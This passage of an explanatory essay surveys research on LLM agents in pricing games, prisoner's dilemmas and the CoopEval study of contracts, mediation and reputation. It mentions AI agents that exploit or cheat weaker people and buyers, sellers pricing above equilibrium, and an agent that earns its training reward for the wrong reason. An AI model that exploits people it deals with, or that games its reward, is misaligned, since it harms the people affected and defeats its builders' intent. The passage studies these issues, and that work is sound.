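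They also asked about self-driving cars that might sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians. The selfish version rated its willingness to buy such a car at 87.5 out of 100 when riding with a coworker, but 20 with a family member. The moral version gave about 66 in both cases. But the selfish version also rated its willingness to buy a car that always protects its passengers at zero with a family member on board, which is hard to explain as self-interest.

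A pricing game provides the result closest to the safety case, since buyers can suffer even though the sellers' instructions don't mention them. Two copies of an agent sold competing products over 300 rounds. In a single round, the equilibrium price was 1.47, and the price that maximized the sellers' joint profit was 1.93. When the prompt emphasized long-run profit, the original GPT-4o charged the most and the moral version the least, though still more than 1.47. When the prompt pointed out the benefits of undercutting, the moral version often charged slightly less than 1.47.

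The low prices seem good for buyers, but they don't follow from the moral formula. The formula leaves out buyers' losses and includes what a seller would earn if its rival charged the same price, which favors a higher price in a single round. With κ = 0.5 and the experiment's demand curve, two sellers who followed the formula exactly would each charge about 1.71. The low prices must have another cause, perhaps a looser idea of moral behavior that the model picked up in training. With only three runs per condition, relying on these low prices would be risky.

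In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using rewards instead of worked examples. One moral reward penalized the agent for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The other, a utilitarian reward, was the sum of both players' payoffs.

These rewards encourage different kinds of kindness. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating then raises the total by 1 whatever the partner does, from 3 to 4 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 3 if it defects. The utilitarian agent should therefore always cooperate, which makes it easy to exploit. The penalty leaves the agent free to defect against a defector. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which moral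 constraints encouraged cooperation but could also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents on four other games, and some of the moral behavior carried over. But the utilitarian agent cooperated even where cooperating lowered the players' joint payoff. It seems to have learned to pick the cooperative action rather than work out which action helps most. Training an agent to give weight to others can therefore also fail because the model earns a high reward for the wrong reason and then does harm in a new situation.

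*MoralReason* (2025) got better results on written dilemmas with a different training method, which rewarded models for reasoning within a particular moral framework. On dilemmas the model hadn't seen, its score for following moral duties rose from about 0.21 to 0.66. Training for utilitarian reasoning also carried over to new dilemmas, but training for virtue ethics, which emphasizes good character, worked less well. These tests only measured reasoning about dilemmas, so they don't show how models treat a partner when money is at stake.

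So training can shift a model's behavior, but it doesn't reliably instill the exact preference the builder intended. Builders would have to test the agent in situations unlike its training. They would also need a reason to train it this way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a course unit, suggests that most people and companies would choose an assistant that gets good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. This fits the simulation by Fernandes and colleagues, in which nobody kept using the utilitarian AI.

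### Changing the game instead

Defenders of payoff maximizers can reasonably reply that selfish agents will cooperate if the rules make cooperation profitable, so nobody has to train them to be fair. Tewolde adds that when agents come from many companies, a platform can't assume they have all had the same moral training.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this idea with six models, each instructed to maximize its own points. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where two players each name a price and the player with the lower price earns a bonus at the other's expense. When they played each game only once, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. An explicit selfish goal apparently removes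 most of the differences between developers' models, at least in one-shot games.

The researchers then added four institutions, one at a time. The examples below use the payoffs from the utilitarian example (2, 1, 3 and 0).

With **repetition**, the same players have an 80 percent chance of playing another round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium with these payoffs if that chance is at least 50 percent. Each model had access to the last three rounds.

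Under **Reputation**, each player gets a new partner every round and a record of that partner's recent games. This record alone can mislead, because a player who punished a defector looks the same as one who cheated a cooperator, so a second version also shows how the partner's earlier partners behaved.

**Mediation** lets players delegate their decisions to a third party that follows a published rule. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. Under this rule, delegating never leaves you worse off. If your partner delegates, you get 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for yourself. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, which is what you would have done anyway.

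**Contracts** attach payments to actions. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2 points. The lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts, then voted for the ones they approved of. Each contract needed every player's consent.

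Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four institutions can support cooperation among selfish players if repeated games are likely enough to continue and the reputation record is full enough. In practice, the institutions' results differed widely. In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 if everyone cooperates. The reputation column shows the simpler version of that institution.

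| Model | No institution | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 62 | 38 | 86 | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9 | 63 | 28 | 87 | 106 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13 | 65 | 20 | 85 | 114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 59 | 33 | 76 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | 50 | 34 | 24 | 45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9 | 54 | 40 | 58 | 78 |
| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 70 | 80 |

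Contracts did best on average, followed by mediation. Repetition worked much better in the two-player prisoner's dilemma (average score 77) than in the three-player public goods game (33). The more detailed reputation record lowered the average score from 32 to 23. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Tewolde suggests that models find it easier to see how a contract changes their payoffs than to interpret another player's history.

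The researchers also simulated what happens when people switch to the models that earn the most. Without an institution, GPT-4o died out and the average score fell to 2. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the average score rose to 99 or 100. So competition can encourage cooperation if the rules reward cooperating.

But contracts left some models much better off than others. Both versions of Gemini scored above 100, meaning they earned more than they would have if everyone had cooperated. A model can do that by collecting payments from other players or by defecting while others cooperate. In the public goods game, Claude earned less on average under contracts than if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude could be "overly nice" in this setting. An agent therefore still has to bargain well over a contract's terms.

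### When no institution protects the other side

These institutions need some combination of future meetings, reliable records, a trusted third party and enforceable payments. A person who sells a used bike to a stranger's agent may have none of them. An agent that cares only about money then has little reason to treat her well if it can get away with cheating her.

A contract with a late-cancellation fee of more than $20 would have stopped the selfish agent from canceling the caterer. But somebody would have had to think of the fee, just as they would have had to think of an instruction against canceling late. Even good contracts can omit something for the same reason instructions can, so the safety case applies to them too.

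A more basic limit is that the theorem covers only outcomes that every player prefers to the selfish equilibrium. In the dictator game, a selfish player keeps everything, and any other division would leave him with less. He would therefore reject a contract that made him share, and he would gain nothing by delegating to a fair mediator. These voluntary institutions can stop players from wasting shared gains, but they don't protect someone who has nothing to offer and no way to retaliate. She has to rely on a law that binds the agent or on the agent's concern for her.

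Other people have an institution available but can't use it well. CoopEval had no human players, but GPT-4o's results suggest how such people might fare. GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the winning mediator and scored 24 where the strongest models scored above 85. In some cases it identified one action as best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable."

In the simulated competition, cooperation rose partly because models like GPT-4o became rarer. A market can't replace a confused customer with a better player, and she might ignore a useful contract or accept a harmful one she doesn't understand. Tewolde lists the exploitation of weaker agents and collusion against outsiders among the questions researchers still have to study.

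A platform could help by making protective terms the default, so that a customer doesn't have to propose or interpret them. It could also combine institutions with a small weight on others. Suppose both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma count each point for their partner as 0.2 points for themselves. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2.4 per round to each, mutual defection is worth 1.2, and defecting alone is still worth 3. If any defection ends cooperation for good, cooperating is at least as good when

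2.4/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + 1.2δ/(1 − δ),

where δ is the probability of another round. This simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3, compared with 1/2 for selfish players. A little concern for others can therefore sustain cooperation in relationships that are too short for selfish agents, although in a single meeting the same two players would still defect.
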